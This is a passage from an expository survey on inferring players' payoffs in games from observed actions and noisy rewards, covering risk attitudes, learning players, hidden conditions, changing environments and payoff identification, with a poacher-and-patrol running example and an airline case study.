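A third patrol can be used to test the logit rule. If the rule holds, the poacher's log-odds fall in a straight line as the patrol's share of days in the North rises, so the third patrol should lie on the line set by the first two. Suppose instead that the poacher follows the rule on only 90% of days and picks an area at random on the rest. The estimated prizes then depend on which two patrols are used. Patrols of 60% and 50% give prizes of about 5.3 and 3.5, while patrols of 60% and 36% give about 4.9 and 3.2.

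The disagreement is hard to detect in practice. Data from the first pair of patrols predict that the poacher will go North on 89% of days when the patrol is at 36%, and the true figure is 87.5%. It would take more than 5,000 days at each of the three patrols to distinguish the two figures reliably. Bergerault and colleagues did not face this problem because their simulated followers obeyed the logit rule exactly.

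## When the same joint action has random outcomes

A poacher who hunts undisturbed in the North gets either 12 or 0, and the observer wants to estimate the average, 6. So far, more data has been enough to handle this kind of randomness. More data helps much less when most of the average comes from rare, large outcomes. It also doesn't help if the observer misjudges how players feel about risk, or assumes they already know the odds when they are still learning them.

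### Rare large outcomes

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) includes a variant of the video game Pong in which a player who concedes a point loses 2/p with probability p, and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is 2 for any p, but the variance is 4(1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. At p = 1, the player loses exactly 2 on every conceded point, so a single observation is enough to learn the average loss. At p = 0.01, the player loses 200 on about one conceded point in a hundred, and the standard deviation is about 20.

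To estimate the average loss to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the normal approximation gives a sample size of 1.96² × 396 / 0.5², or about 6,100 conceded points. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, gives about 295,000.

Shorter records are not just imprecise. The table shows what an observer would conclude from 100 conceded points.

| Large losses on record | Probability | Estimated average loss |
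|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 2 |
| 2 | 18% | 4 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 6 or more |

In the first case all 100 observations are the same, so the usual standard error is zero and the wrong estimate looks certain. The observer would have reason to doubt it only if they knew from some other source that a loss of 200 is possible.

Players who judge one another by results have the same problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer built agents that decide whether to cooperate solely from their own past rewards, which is useful when a partner's actions are hidden. These agents did well in several games where each side is tempted to cheat, but the researchers also showed the limits of relying only on consequences. At p = 0.01, an agent that has conceded 50 points to an aggressive partner still has a 61% chance of having lost nothing, in which case the partner looks harmless. If a cooperative partner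 scores once by accident, the agent may lose 200, as much as it would normally lose over 100 points. The researchers argue that an agent should also consider the intention behind an action, which requires seeing the action.

Suppose an undisturbed day in the North of the park yielded 600 with probability 1%, instead of 12 with probability 50%. The average would still be 6, but estimating it to within 0.5 would take about 55,000 such days instead of about 550.

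An observer might learn faster here from a record of actions alone. A poacher who knows the odds and cares only about the average is indifferent between the two gambles, so the patrol's equilibrium share in the North stays at 60%. The observer could infer the ratio of the average prizes without seeing a payment of 600. But few people would value the two gambles equally, and a poacher may not know that the chance is 1%.

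### Attitude to risk

Suppose the poacher values money by its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. An undisturbed day in the North is then worth ½ × √12 + ½ × √0, or about 1.73, and one in the South is worth √4, or 2. The poacher prefers the South, although the North pays more on average.

In equilibrium, the patrol must make this poacher indifferent, so 1.73(1 − p) = 2p, and the patrol goes North on about 46% of days instead of 60%. An observer who assumes that the poacher is risk-neutral, meaning that the poacher cares only about the average amount of money, will infer that the northern prize is 0.87 times the southern one, when it is actually 1.5 times as large.

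The estimate is correct in units of utility, because 1.73 is 0.87 times 2. Reading it as money is a mistake, and it matters if the risk changes. If the North starts to pay exactly 6 every day, the average stays the same, but the patrol's equilibrium share rises from 46% to 55%, because a certain 6 is worth √6, or 2.45, to this poacher. An observer who read the estimate as money would expect the share to stay at 46%.

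Even then the share is not 60%, because the poacher still risks capture. In a game, results are uncertain even if every joint action has a fixed outcome, because the other players randomise.

#### Data that separate risk attitude from payoff

The most direct evidence comes from choices with known amounts and odds. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a menu of paired lotteries and measured each person's risk aversion by the point at which they switched to the riskier lottery.

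A simpler menu would work for the poacher, with a choice between an even chance of 12 or 0 and a certain amount that varies. A risk-neutral poacher switches to the certain amount when it reaches 6, and the square-root poacher switches at 3. If the utility of an amount x is x^(1 − r), where r measures risk aversion, a poacher who prefers a certain 4 to the gamble must have an r above 0.37. One who also prefers the gamble to a certain 2 must have an r below 0.61. Offers closer to 3 narrow the range around the true value, 0.5.

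If the observer knows that r = 0.5 and that half of northern days are good, the patrol's 46% gives the equation 0.54 × ½ × √N = 0.46 × √S, where N is the value of a good northern day and S is the southern prize. N is then about 3S, so the northern average is about one and a half times the southern prize, which is correct.

The stakes in the menu should resemble those in the game. Most of Holt and Laury's subjects were risk-averse even over a few dollars, and subjects became sharply more risk-averse when real payoffs were multiplied by up to 90. Multiplying hypothetical payoffs made little difference.

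Observing the same player in several environments can also help. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a single decision-maker's series of actions with a reward function for the task and a separate utility function for the total reward, which represents attitude to risk. If nothing in the environment is random, the utility function has no effect on behaviour, so we can learn something about the rewards alone from choices made there.

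The observer may know the rewards and want to infer the utility function, know the utility function and want to infer the rewards, or know neither. Lazzati and Metelli solve the first case, which they regard as a step towards the last and hardest. Even when the rewards are known and behaviour is observed perfectly, many utility functions usually fit the behaviour in a single environment, and some give wrong predictions when the odds or rewards change. Observing behaviour in several environments reduces this ambiguity.

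Their model also allows choices to depend on past winnings. They expect most people who have won nothing so far to prefer a certain €50 to a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, but to take the gamble if they have already won €1,000. If poachers behave this way, an observer who ignores the previous week's catch will see what looks like an unexplained change in their preferences.

#### Risk attitudes estimated from games

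*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) tested whether risk aversion explains why people depart from equilibrium. In one game, each player chose between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proved that if players are risk-neutral, one of the two should take the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, however imprecise the players' choices are. People in that role took it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions.

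The researchers then estimated r jointly with the precision of the logit rule. They got 0.44 for this game and 0.42 and 0.43 for two other sets of games. The same people's choices between lotteries gave 0.31, and the values estimated from those lotteries closely predicted average play in the game. In one of the other experiments, people had earned lottery tickets instead of money, which in theory makes everyone risk-neutral, but the estimate of 0.42 suggests that this did not work.

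These results show that risk attitude can be fairly stable, at least in games of a similar type. But the researchers knew what every outcome paid, so they had to estimate only r and the precision. An observer who must also estimate the payoffs may not find risk attitude as stable.

*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports less encouraging evidence that fitting the logit model to two similar games can require very different risk attitudes. In one pair, the first game implied extreme risk aversion, while the second was consistent with either risk aversion or extreme risk-seeking. In another pair, one game implied moderate risk-seeking, and no risk attitude could explain the other. People's tastes are unlikely to change so much between similar games, so the risk parameter was probably compensating for some other error in the model. Bajari and Hortacsu's implausibly high estimates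 from auction bids may have a similar cause.

Risk attitude sometimes hardly matters. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), allowing for risk aversion had little effect on the number of people whose choices contradicted the logit model and similar models, because the relative differences in payoffs between the games were modest. An observer should worry most about risk attitude when one action offers a much larger prize than another, as in the 1% chance of 600.

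A fallback option can also hide a player's risk aversion. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) analyses people who have alternatives that the observer cannot see. Suppose the square-root poacher can earn 1 by collecting firewood after an empty day in the North. Without patrols, the North is then worth ½ × √12 + ½ × √1, or 2.23, compared with 2 in the South. The poacher takes the gamble and looks less risk-averse, although the poacher's tastes have not changed. If the observer knows nothing about the alternatives, a person's choices give only a lower limit on their true risk aversion.

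### Players who are still learning the odds

A player who doesn't know the odds acts on an estimate of them, so a record of actions alone reveals what the player believed at the time. These beliefs may come to match the true payoffs with experience, but only if the player keeps trying the alternatives.

Suppose there are no patrols, and a new poacher tries each area once, then always hunts in the area with the better average so far. The South always yields 4. If the first northern hunt yields nothing, which happens half the time, the northern average is 0, and the poacher never goes back to correct it. A poacher who starts well may still leave after a later run of bad days. In total, about 62% of poachers who follow this rule abandon the North for good, even though it is the better area. An observer who took these poachers' actions as evidence of the true payoffs would rank the South first.

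A full-payoff record from one of these poachers is misleading too. The poacher leaves the North only when the northern average falls below 4, so the record of any poacher who has left understates the true value of 6. The usual error bounds don't apply, because the results determined when the sampling stopped.

#### When both players learn

In *Exploitation by Exploration*, Sykulski, Adams and Jennings simulated pairs of players who both faced this problem. Each player saw the other's action and its own noisy reward, averaged its rewards for each joint action, and chose the action that seemed best against the opponent's past behaviour. The researchers ran each 50-round game 100,000 times.

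One game was a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and mutual defection gave each −1. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −2. Defecting is always better for the individual, so players who knew the payoffs would defect at once. When the payoffs were unknown, about half the pairs settled on mutual defection, but many others kept cooperating because an unlucky early reward had made defection look worse than it was. This mistake benefited both players, raising the average payoff to −0.01 with little noise and −0.19 with more, compared with −1 for players who knew the payoffs.

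If a pair kept cooperating, an observer who assumed equilibrium would wrongly infer from the equilibrium inequalities that the payoff from cooperating is at least as high as the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. In this game, the payoffs are 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. An observer who knew the money payoffs might instead conclude that the players were altruistic.

A longer game would not necessarily correct the error. Sykulski and colleagues sketch a proof that two such players can stay on any combination of fixed actions forever. One very bad reward can push a player's estimate for an alternative below the true value of the current action. From then on, the player updates only the current action's average, which has a positive probability of never falling below the alternative's estimate.

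Exploration, which means sometimes choosing the action that looks worse, reduces this risk. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choose the same action, and the other wins if they don't. A player who explored less than half the time earned more on average than an opponent who never explored, even though neither role has an advantage. The explorer corrected its own errors and took advantage of opponents who were stuck on one action.

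#### How much exploration is enough

Chapman, Leslie and colleagues, in *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, work out how quickly exploration can fade. A single player can explore with probability proportional to 1/t in round t and still try every action infinitely often. If two players do this independently, the guaranteed probability of a particular joint action falls as 1/t², which has a finite sum, so they may try that joint action only finitely many times. If each of N players keeps the probability of every action above a constant times t^(−1/N), every player's estimate for every joint action converges to the true average.

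If exploration fades somewhat more slowly still, players using certain learning rules provably end up in a Nash equilibrium in several classes of games, including potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing action. The park game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, so this result doesn't cover it.

They tested the methods in a three-player game with two equilibria, one giving every player 5 and the other giving every player 2. The noise was at least as large as the payoffs. After 800 rounds, 83% to 86% of actual play was at an equilibrium under the three new methods, and much of the rest was deliberate exploration. Two other methods, whose exploration faded too fast, reached an equilibrium in about 92% and 96% of runs. The remaining runs were stuck on wrong estimates, and continuing to 2,500 rounds brought no noticeable improvement.

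Stopping early therefore looked better in the short run, and only a minority of runs got stuck outside equilibrium. An observer cannot tell which ones from the actions alone, because stuck players look as settled as players in equilibrium.

#### Language models that learn their own payoffs

In the repeated games that Kang analyses, players learn more systematically from their private, noisy payoffs. A player starts with a finite list of possible tables of its own average payoffs. After every round, it gives more weight to the tables under which the payoffs it has received are more likely. It does the same with a list of strategies its opponents might be using. It then draws one table and one strategy at random according to these weights, and follows the best long-term plan for that combination.

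Kang proves that such players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, under several assumptions.

- The players know what kind of noise affects their payoffs.
- Both lists contain the truth.
- Experience eventually rules out every wrong entry that would affect a player's decisions.
- The players actually carry out the plans they select.
- The game does not belong to a class that includes rock–paper–scissors. The park game is in this class as well, so the theorem says nothing about the patrol and the poacher.

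The players may never learn their whole payoff tables. Their estimates of payoffs that do not affect their decisions along the path of play can stay wrong indefinitely, and an observer cannot infer payoffs from the players' behaviour if the players never learned them.

In the experiments, two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a contest between shops over price promotions. The prompt described a cooperative pattern that the opponent would probably follow. The table shows how often play matched that pattern in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs. The simpler methods either chose an action directly or predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it.

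| Method | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Kang's method | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |
| Simpler methods | 0% | 0–15% |

With Kang's method, 90.5% to 100% of late play was still consistent with some equilibrium when players had to learn the payoffs. The true payoffs were the same in both columns, so having to learn them alone changed what players did in about a quarter of the late rounds. The task was also easier than most real ones, because every player's list of payoff tables included the true one, and the alternatives were spread evenly around it.

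An observer who has records of the players' payoffs as well as their actions need not assume that the players know the odds. The observer can work out what a player had seen before each day and compare that day's choice with the beliefs this experience would support. In the park, a poacher who avoids the North after three empty hunts there is acting reasonably on poor evidence, so the observer can infer little from that choice about the true average payoff there.

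### Whether the observer sees the chance event

Payoffs can seem random because the record is incomplete. Chapman and colleagues point out that when players can't see one another's actions, their payoffs seem random even if each joint action has a fixed result. The same happens when a record includes the poacher's catches but not the patrol's movements. In equilibrium, northern hunts average 2.4, but that average mixes captures with undisturbed days, and it changes whenever the patrol changes its habits.

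A hidden condition harms the estimates more when players respond to it. In the earlier example, an undisturbed day in the North has a payoff of 12 with a herd and 0 without one. A herd is there on half of all days, but the observer never learns which. If the poacher can check for fresh tracks before choosing an area, it goes North on 90% of days with a herd and 10% of days without one. If the patrol can check for tracks, it goes North on 80% of days with a herd and 40% of days without one. A player who can't check goes North at its usual rate, which is 50% for the poacher and 60% for the patrol.

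The observer averages the poacher's payoffs over all undisturbed northern hunts.

| Who sees the tracks | Share of these hunts with a herd | Average payoff on record |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 6 |
| Poacher only | 90% | 10.8 |
| Patrol only | 25% | 3 |
| Both | 75% | 9 |

The true average over all days is 6 in every row. When somebody sees the tracks, the recorded hunts are a biased sample of days, and a longer record makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Suppose the park closes the South, and a poacher who used to follow the tracks must hunt in the North every day. The observer who recorded 10.8 would expect undisturbed hunts to keep averaging 10.8, but they would average 6.

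If the record shows whether there was a herd, the observer can correct the bias by averaging separately over days with and without one, then weighting each average by how often that condition occurs. Here this gives ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 in every row. Waugh and colleagues' method also needs such a record. The correction requires some hunts under each condition. If a poacher never went North without a herd, there would be no data for the second average.

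Simulations avoid the problem because the analyst, not the player, decides which joint action to run. An observer who is also a player can get part of this benefit by choosing actions at random, regardless of the tracks. A patrol that did so would remove the bias in the third row, but the poacher could still follow the herd.

If the condition stays hidden, the observer can still bound the average payoff of an undisturbed northern hunt. Suppose only the poacher sees the tracks, and the observer knows that northern payoffs lie between 0 and 12. The poacher goes North on half of all days, and undisturbed hunts on those days average 10.8. On the other days, they would have averaged between 0 and 12. The overall average is therefore between ½ × 10.8 + ½ × 0 = 5.4 and ½ × 10.8 + ½ × 12 = 11.4. This range contains the true average of 6 and lies above the 4 available in the South, so the North is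 worth more, but observing more days of the same kind will not narrow the range.

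## When the environment changes during observation

If a herd visits the North on half of all days, the poacher's payoff is random but the odds stay the same. The problem is harder if the odds change, for example because a drought makes herds rarer every month. Stationarity then fails, and the older observations come from a game the players no longer face. Some changes help, however, because players' reactions to them can reveal payoffs that could not be inferred if the environment were stable.

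### Payoffs, transition laws and strategies

Payoffs can change, as when the price of ivory rises. The *transition law* can also change. It gives the probability of each possible next situation, or *state*, after every joint action. For example, a hunt may drive the herd away for a week in a dry year but only for a day in a wet year. Finally, the other players can change their strategies while the payoffs and the transition law stay the same.

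*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures changes in rewards separately from changes in transition probabilities, by summing how much each changes from one episode to the next. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a long history may work well for estimating rewards that drift slowly, but it can do harm after an agent's actions suddenly start to have different effects.

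An observer who sees only actions may be unable to tell what has changed. Suppose the patrol used to guard the North on 60% of days and now does so on 50%. If the players are in equilibrium, the poacher's two prizes must have become equal. But the patrol could have the same record if the prizes were still 6 and 4 and new rangers were learning where to go.

The poacher's record can help show whether the prizes have changed. A logit poacher with a precision of 1, as before, responds to the new patrol by going North on 73% of days if the prizes are still 6 and 4, and on half of days if they are now equal. But a poacher who hasn't noticed the patrol could also split his days evenly.

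Learning is less of an obstacle if the observer knows how the player learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the agent adjusts its strategy in small steps toward higher reward, and that the observer knows the step size. Suppose the patrol changes its northern probability each day by 0.01 times the slope of its expected payoff. If a meeting is worth m and the poacher goes North on 40% of days, the slope is 0.4m − 0.6m = −0.2m. If the probability falls by one percentage point a day, then 0.01 × 0.2m = 0.01, so m = 5. An observer who assumed a step size of 0.02 would estimate m as 2.5.

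*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the learner either has low regret or gradually approaches the logit rule. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's rewards and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### How far back to average

An observer with recorded payoffs doesn't have to explain anybody's behaviour, but must decide how much of the record to use. Suppose the expected payoff of a joint action moves by at most c between one play and the next, and the observer averages the last w plays. If single payoffs have a standard deviation of s, noise contributes a typical error of s/√w. The expected payoff k plays ago may differ from today's by up to ck, so over the whole window the average difference is at most about cw/2. Together,

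error ≈ s/√w + cw/2

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest at w = (s/c)^(2/3), where it equals 1.5 × (s²c)^(1/3).

An undisturbed northern hunt brings 12 or 0 with equal probability, so s = 6. The table shows the error if the average drifts by 0.01 per hunt.

| Hunts averaged | Noise | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 71 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
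| 200 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 2.50 | 2.77 |

However long the record is, the best window is about 71 hunts, which gives an error of about 1.07. The error would fall to 0.5 only if the drift were about ten times slower. In equilibrium these hunts happen on only 20% of days, so 71 of them take nearly a year.

The drift term assumes the worst case, in which the payoff keeps moving in one direction at its maximum speed. If the payoff goes up or down by 0.01 at random after each hunt, most of the movement cancels out. The best window is then about 1,000 hunts, and the typical error is about 0.26. An observer who knows something about the pattern of the drift can therefore estimate the payoff much more accurately than one who knows only its maximum speed.

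Often the observer doesn't know how much the environment drifts. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a rule that chooses the window from the data. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the longer and shorter windows give similar estimates. When the estimates differ by more than noise could plausibly explain, it stops and keeps the shorter window. They prove that the resulting error is at most a constant factor larger than the best guarantee available to somebody who knew the drift. If nothing drifts, the rule uses at least half of the record. However, the guaranteed error includes 21 times the bound on noise, so the guarantee is more useful for long records than for a few hundred hunts.

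*Discounting* is a smoother alternative. The observer gives a weight of 1 to the latest payoff, ρ to the one before, ρ² to the one before that, and so on, where ρ is slightly below 1. In practice this takes one line of arithmetic per play:

new estimate = ρ × old estimate + (1 − ρ) × latest payoff

For the drifting northern prize, the best ρ is about 0.972 and gives an error of 1.06, nearly the same as the best window. The observer also needs to store only one number. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea to infer unobserved rewards. Its step size stays constant instead of shrinking as data accumulate, so the estimate can follow a reward that jumps at unknown times.

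### Sudden changes

If payoffs change suddenly and then stay constant, the observer can do better by finding the change and discarding the data from before it. Suppose the northern prize drops from an average of 6 to 4, and the observer declares a change when the average of recent hunts differs from the old average by three standard errors. With a standard deviation of 6, a difference of 2 equals three standard errors after 81 hunts. A drop to 5 would take 324 hunts.

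With a threshold of two standard errors, the observer would need only 36 hunts to detect the larger drop. But when nothing had changed, about one check in 20 would raise a false alarm, compared with one in 370 for the stricter threshold. The observer also doesn't know when the change happened, and checking many possible dates makes a false alarm more likely. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) presents tests that keep both false alarms and late detections below chosen rates when the observer knows neither the old distribution of payoffs nor the new one.

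Changes in strategy also take a long time to detect. If the patrol used to guard the North on 60% of days and now guards it on 50%, even an observer who knows the old rate needs about 220 days at the new rate before the difference reaches three standard errors, and the patrol may have changed its strategy again by then.

A player who avoids an action won't notice that its payoff has changed. The learning procedure in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) therefore tries every action at regular intervals and restarts when a detector signals a change. If there are two actions and a tenth of rounds are reserved for these trials, each action gets one forced trial every 20 rounds. An outside observer can't order such trials, so when the player avoids an action, the observer will also miss changes in its payoff.

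*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who never sees the opponent's actions, so a new opposing strategy looks like a change in the environment. Its algorithm also restarts when conditions seem to have changed. The player's total shortfall, measured against what it could have secured against the strategies the opponent actually used, grows as √K over K episodes if the opponent never changes strategy. It grows as √(LK) with L changes, and as K^(2/3) in the worst case. Over 10,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is 100 with no changes, 200 with four changes, and about 460 in the worst case. The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance. But a player can use it to learn to play well without learning the payoff of each joint action, because the player's record leaves out the opponent's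 actions.

### Players who lag behind

When the game changes, the players must adapt too, and an observer who assumes equilibrium will misread those who react slowly. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one player's equilibrium choice is 1 for the first half of the game and −1 for the second. A player who always picks whatever would have done best over all past rounds ends up at 0. Yet the player's average regret goes to zero as the game gets longer, because no single fixed choice would have done much better.

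Players can therefore have low regret over a whole record even if their final behaviour is far from the current equilibrium. The researchers propose a discounted measure that gives recent rounds more weight, so a player can keep it near zero only by staying close to the current equilibrium. They prove that players who adjust by gradient steps achieve this if the equilibrium moves less and less from one round to the next. The proof also requires each player's payoff to curve around its best choice. The park's payoffs don't meet this condition because they change linearly with either side's probabilities.

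*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) includes a pricing example with the same lag. Two sellers each charge either 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, customers care little about price, and charging 2 is better whatever the rival does. In the second half, customers become more sensitive to price, and charging 1 is better. In simulations where both sellers used Exp3, a standard low-regret algorithm, they settled on the high price in the first half but did not converge to the low price in the second. An observer who assumed the sellers were in equilibrium in the second half would take the remaining high prices as evidence that charging 2 was still better.

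Crippa and colleagues show that algorithms built for changing conditions can avoid this. The players must do nearly as well as the best sequence of actions with a limited number of switches, not just the best single action. Restarting an ordinary low-regret algorithm from time to time can be enough. Under mild conditions, play then follows the changing game's coarse correlated equilibria on average, as long as the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a player's algorithm allows for fewer switches than the game has changes, then in some games play never comes to follow these equilibria.

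The observer can then apply the equilibrium inequalities separately to each stretch between changes. The observer must know when the changes occurred, and each stretch must be long enough to give accurate frequencies.

### Payoffs that change without being recorded

If payoffs are unrecorded and may change at any time, we can infer very little about them from the players' actions. If the prizes in the park could be different every day, for example, each day would be a separate game with a single observed joint action, and nearly any prizes could explain it.

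Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for a single agent who follows the logit rule while planning ahead. Write πₜ(a|s) for the observed probability of action a in state s at time t, and γ for the weight the agent gives to the next step. Then the rewards that explain the behaviour are exactly those of the form

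rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γ · E[νₜ₊₁(next state)]

where the observer may choose any number νₜ(s) for each state and time. The freedom arises because a reward for being somewhere now can be offset by a change in the reward for getting there. A 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps has 1,250 of these free numbers. A reward that stays constant has to satisfy the equation at every step at once, which removes much of the freedom.

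Shehab and colleagues offer two alternatives to assuming a constant reward. One is to assume *sparsity*, meaning that the reward seldom changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. When this becomes impossible, it marks a change and begins a new interval. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes.

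In a test on simulated agents whose reward changed five times, the method found all five changes when it had eight million recorded journeys across the grid. With one million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 about one. It never found more than five, so a shortage of data led to missed changes rather than false ones. Few observers of real people will have even 200,000 repetitions of the same 50 steps.

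The other assumption is *low rank*, which means that the reward at every moment is a mixture of the same few features, with weights that vary over time. For example, an agent may care about water at some times and home at others. The observer doesn't need to know the features in advance. Finding the smallest number of features is computationally hard, so the researchers minimise the *nuclear norm*, a standard substitute that is easier to compute. In their test, this recovered both landmarks. In a grid with new obstacles, the estimated rewards predicted behaviour almost as well as the true ones, and better than those from a method that assumed a constant reward.

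These agents act alone. In a game, the observer would also need to know the other players' strategies at each step, because a rival's new strategy can change a player's behaviour just as a new reward can.

### What a change can reveal

So far, changes in the environment have been a problem, but a record without any also gives little information about payoffs. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out which changes are informative when players care about the future. They assume that players choose by the logit rule or a similar known rule, and that the observer knows the transition laws, how much players discount later payoffs, and the exact probabilities of everyone's actions. Even under these assumptions, two obstacles remain, and overcoming each requires a different kind of change.

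#### New transition laws

A player's choice reflects both what an action pays now and what it leads to later. Suppose there is a herd in the North today and the poacher can hunt or rest. Hunting brings a gain of g today, but reduces the chance that the herd will still be there tomorrow from 80% to 50%. Having the herd there tomorrow is worth v, and the poacher counts tomorrow's payoffs at 90% of today's. If the game ends tomorrow and the poacher's precision is 1, the log-odds of hunting are

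g − 0.9 × 0.3 × v = g − 0.27v

Suppose the observed log-odds are 1. A poacher who gains 1 from hunting and doesn't care about tomorrow fits this, and so does one who gains 3.7 and values tomorrow's herd at 10.

In a wetter year, hunting reduces the chance only from 80% to 70%, so the log-odds become g − 0.09v. The first poacher would still have log-odds of 1, but the second would now have 2.8. If the observer sees 2.8, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.18v = 1.8, so v = 10 and g = 3.7.

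A new patrol strategy could not have settled this, because raising v by 10 and the gain from hunting by 2.7 wherever the patrol is would not change the poacher's choices against any patrol.

In longer games, observing play under one transition law leaves as many hidden adjustments of this kind as there are states. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, discusses the same ambiguity for single decision-makers, where a common remedy is to assume that one action's payoff is known in every state. Liu and Lin show that observing play under a second transition law usually removes the ambiguity without that assumption, except for a constant added to all payoffs, which no choice can reveal.

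#### New rival strategies

As in games without a future, observed choices identify only the gain averaged over the patrol's actions. If the patrol is in the North half of the time, an average gain of 3.7 could be 3.7 whether or not the patrol is there, or 7.4 when it is away and 0 when it is there. A wetter year changes the weight on v but not this average, so we can distinguish the two cases only if the patrol changes its strategy.

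Two patrol strategies are enough in this two-day example, but not in a game that continues. Suppose the poacher also receives the amounts in the first two rows below, whether hunting or resting. The other rows show the averages of these amounts under three patrol strategies, which can depend on whether there is a herd.

| | Herd | No herd |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol in the North | +2.5 | +5 |
| Patrol in the South | −2.5 | −5 |
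| *Average if the patrol goes North on 50% of days in both states* | 0 | 0 |
| *Average if it goes North on 70% of days with a herd and 60% without* | 1 | 1 |
| *Average if it goes North on 60% of days in both states* | 0.5 | 1 |

The amounts don't depend on the poacher's action, so they can influence a choice only by making one state more attractive than the other. Under the first two strategies, the average amount is the same in both states, so the poacher behaves as if the amounts did not exist. The third strategy makes days without a herd more attractive by 0.5, which affects the choice between hunting and resting.

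Liu and Lin's smallest case has two states and two actions for each side, so one player has eight unknown payoffs. Three rival strategies under one transition law give six equations, which leaves two ambiguities. Under two laws they give twelve equations, seven of them independent, which is enough to fix everything except the constant. This requires at least three strategies and at least two laws, and having more of one does not make up for having too few of the other.

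The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rivals, unless the observer can restrict how rivals affect payoffs. The table gives the smallest number of strategies that is sufficient for five rivals, each active or inactive, in a game with at least 32 states and two transition laws.

| How rivals affect the player's payoff | Combinations of rival strategies needed |
|---|---|
| Every additional active rival has the same effect | 3 |
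| Each rival has its own separate effect | 7 |
| Pairs of rivals can also have joint effects | 17 |
| Every combination of rivals can have its own effect | 33 |

In the first three rows, one transition law can also be enough if the observer sees more strategies.

#### Why similar strategies reveal little

The observer estimates a rival's effect by dividing the change in the player's log-odds by the change in the rival's probability of being active. Three rival strategies with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are therefore enough in number but too close together to give a precise estimate without a lot of data. If the rival's probability changes by 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the change in log-odds becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimated effect. If it changes by 0.01, the same error becomes 5. To compensate, the observer must measure the log-odds ten times as accurately, which takes a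 hundred times as much data because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

Joint effects of two rivals are even harder to estimate. When rivals choose independently, a joint effect can be detected only through the product of the changes in their choice probabilities. Reducing both changes from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the product from 0.01 to 0.0001 and requires 10,000 times as much data. Liu and Lin prove that no design can avoid these rates, however many transition laws or similar strategies it includes.

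Their simulations show the same effect. They measure variation by the distance between the rival's strategies and a common baseline, adding up the differences in the probabilities of its actions. When they reduced this distance from 0.4 to 0.02 in 2,000 simulated markets with one rival, the confidence interval for the best-measured payoff that depended on the rival widened from about 0.3 to about 8.8. The interval for a payoff that did not depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11.

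Ordinary confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they treat the estimated strategies and transition laws as exact. With two rivals and 8,000 markets, supposed 95% intervals for the rival-dependent payoffs contained the true value only 75% to 78% of the time. Liu and Lin use a method that allows for errors in those estimates and remains valid when the data contain little information. In the same design, its joint confidence set for all the payoffs contained the true values 95% of the time.

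#### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin applied this method to US airlines to find out how much they could learn from natural variation about Southwest's effect on American's payoffs. They used government records for 2016 to 2019 on routes between the 40 largest cities, and counted an airline as active if it made at least 12 departures in a quarter. The state consisted of the level of demand and whether each airline had served the route in the previous quarter. To get different rival strategies, they divided the data into six groups by period and route length.

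The sample has 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so there were few chances to observe what American does when Southwest is not active. The measured distance between Southwest's strategies was 1.24, but the typical combination of group and state had only eight observations, and correcting for the resulting noise reduced the distance to 0.68. The researchers also divided the data in other ways, and in three of the five versions they tried, the variation was indistinguishable from noise.

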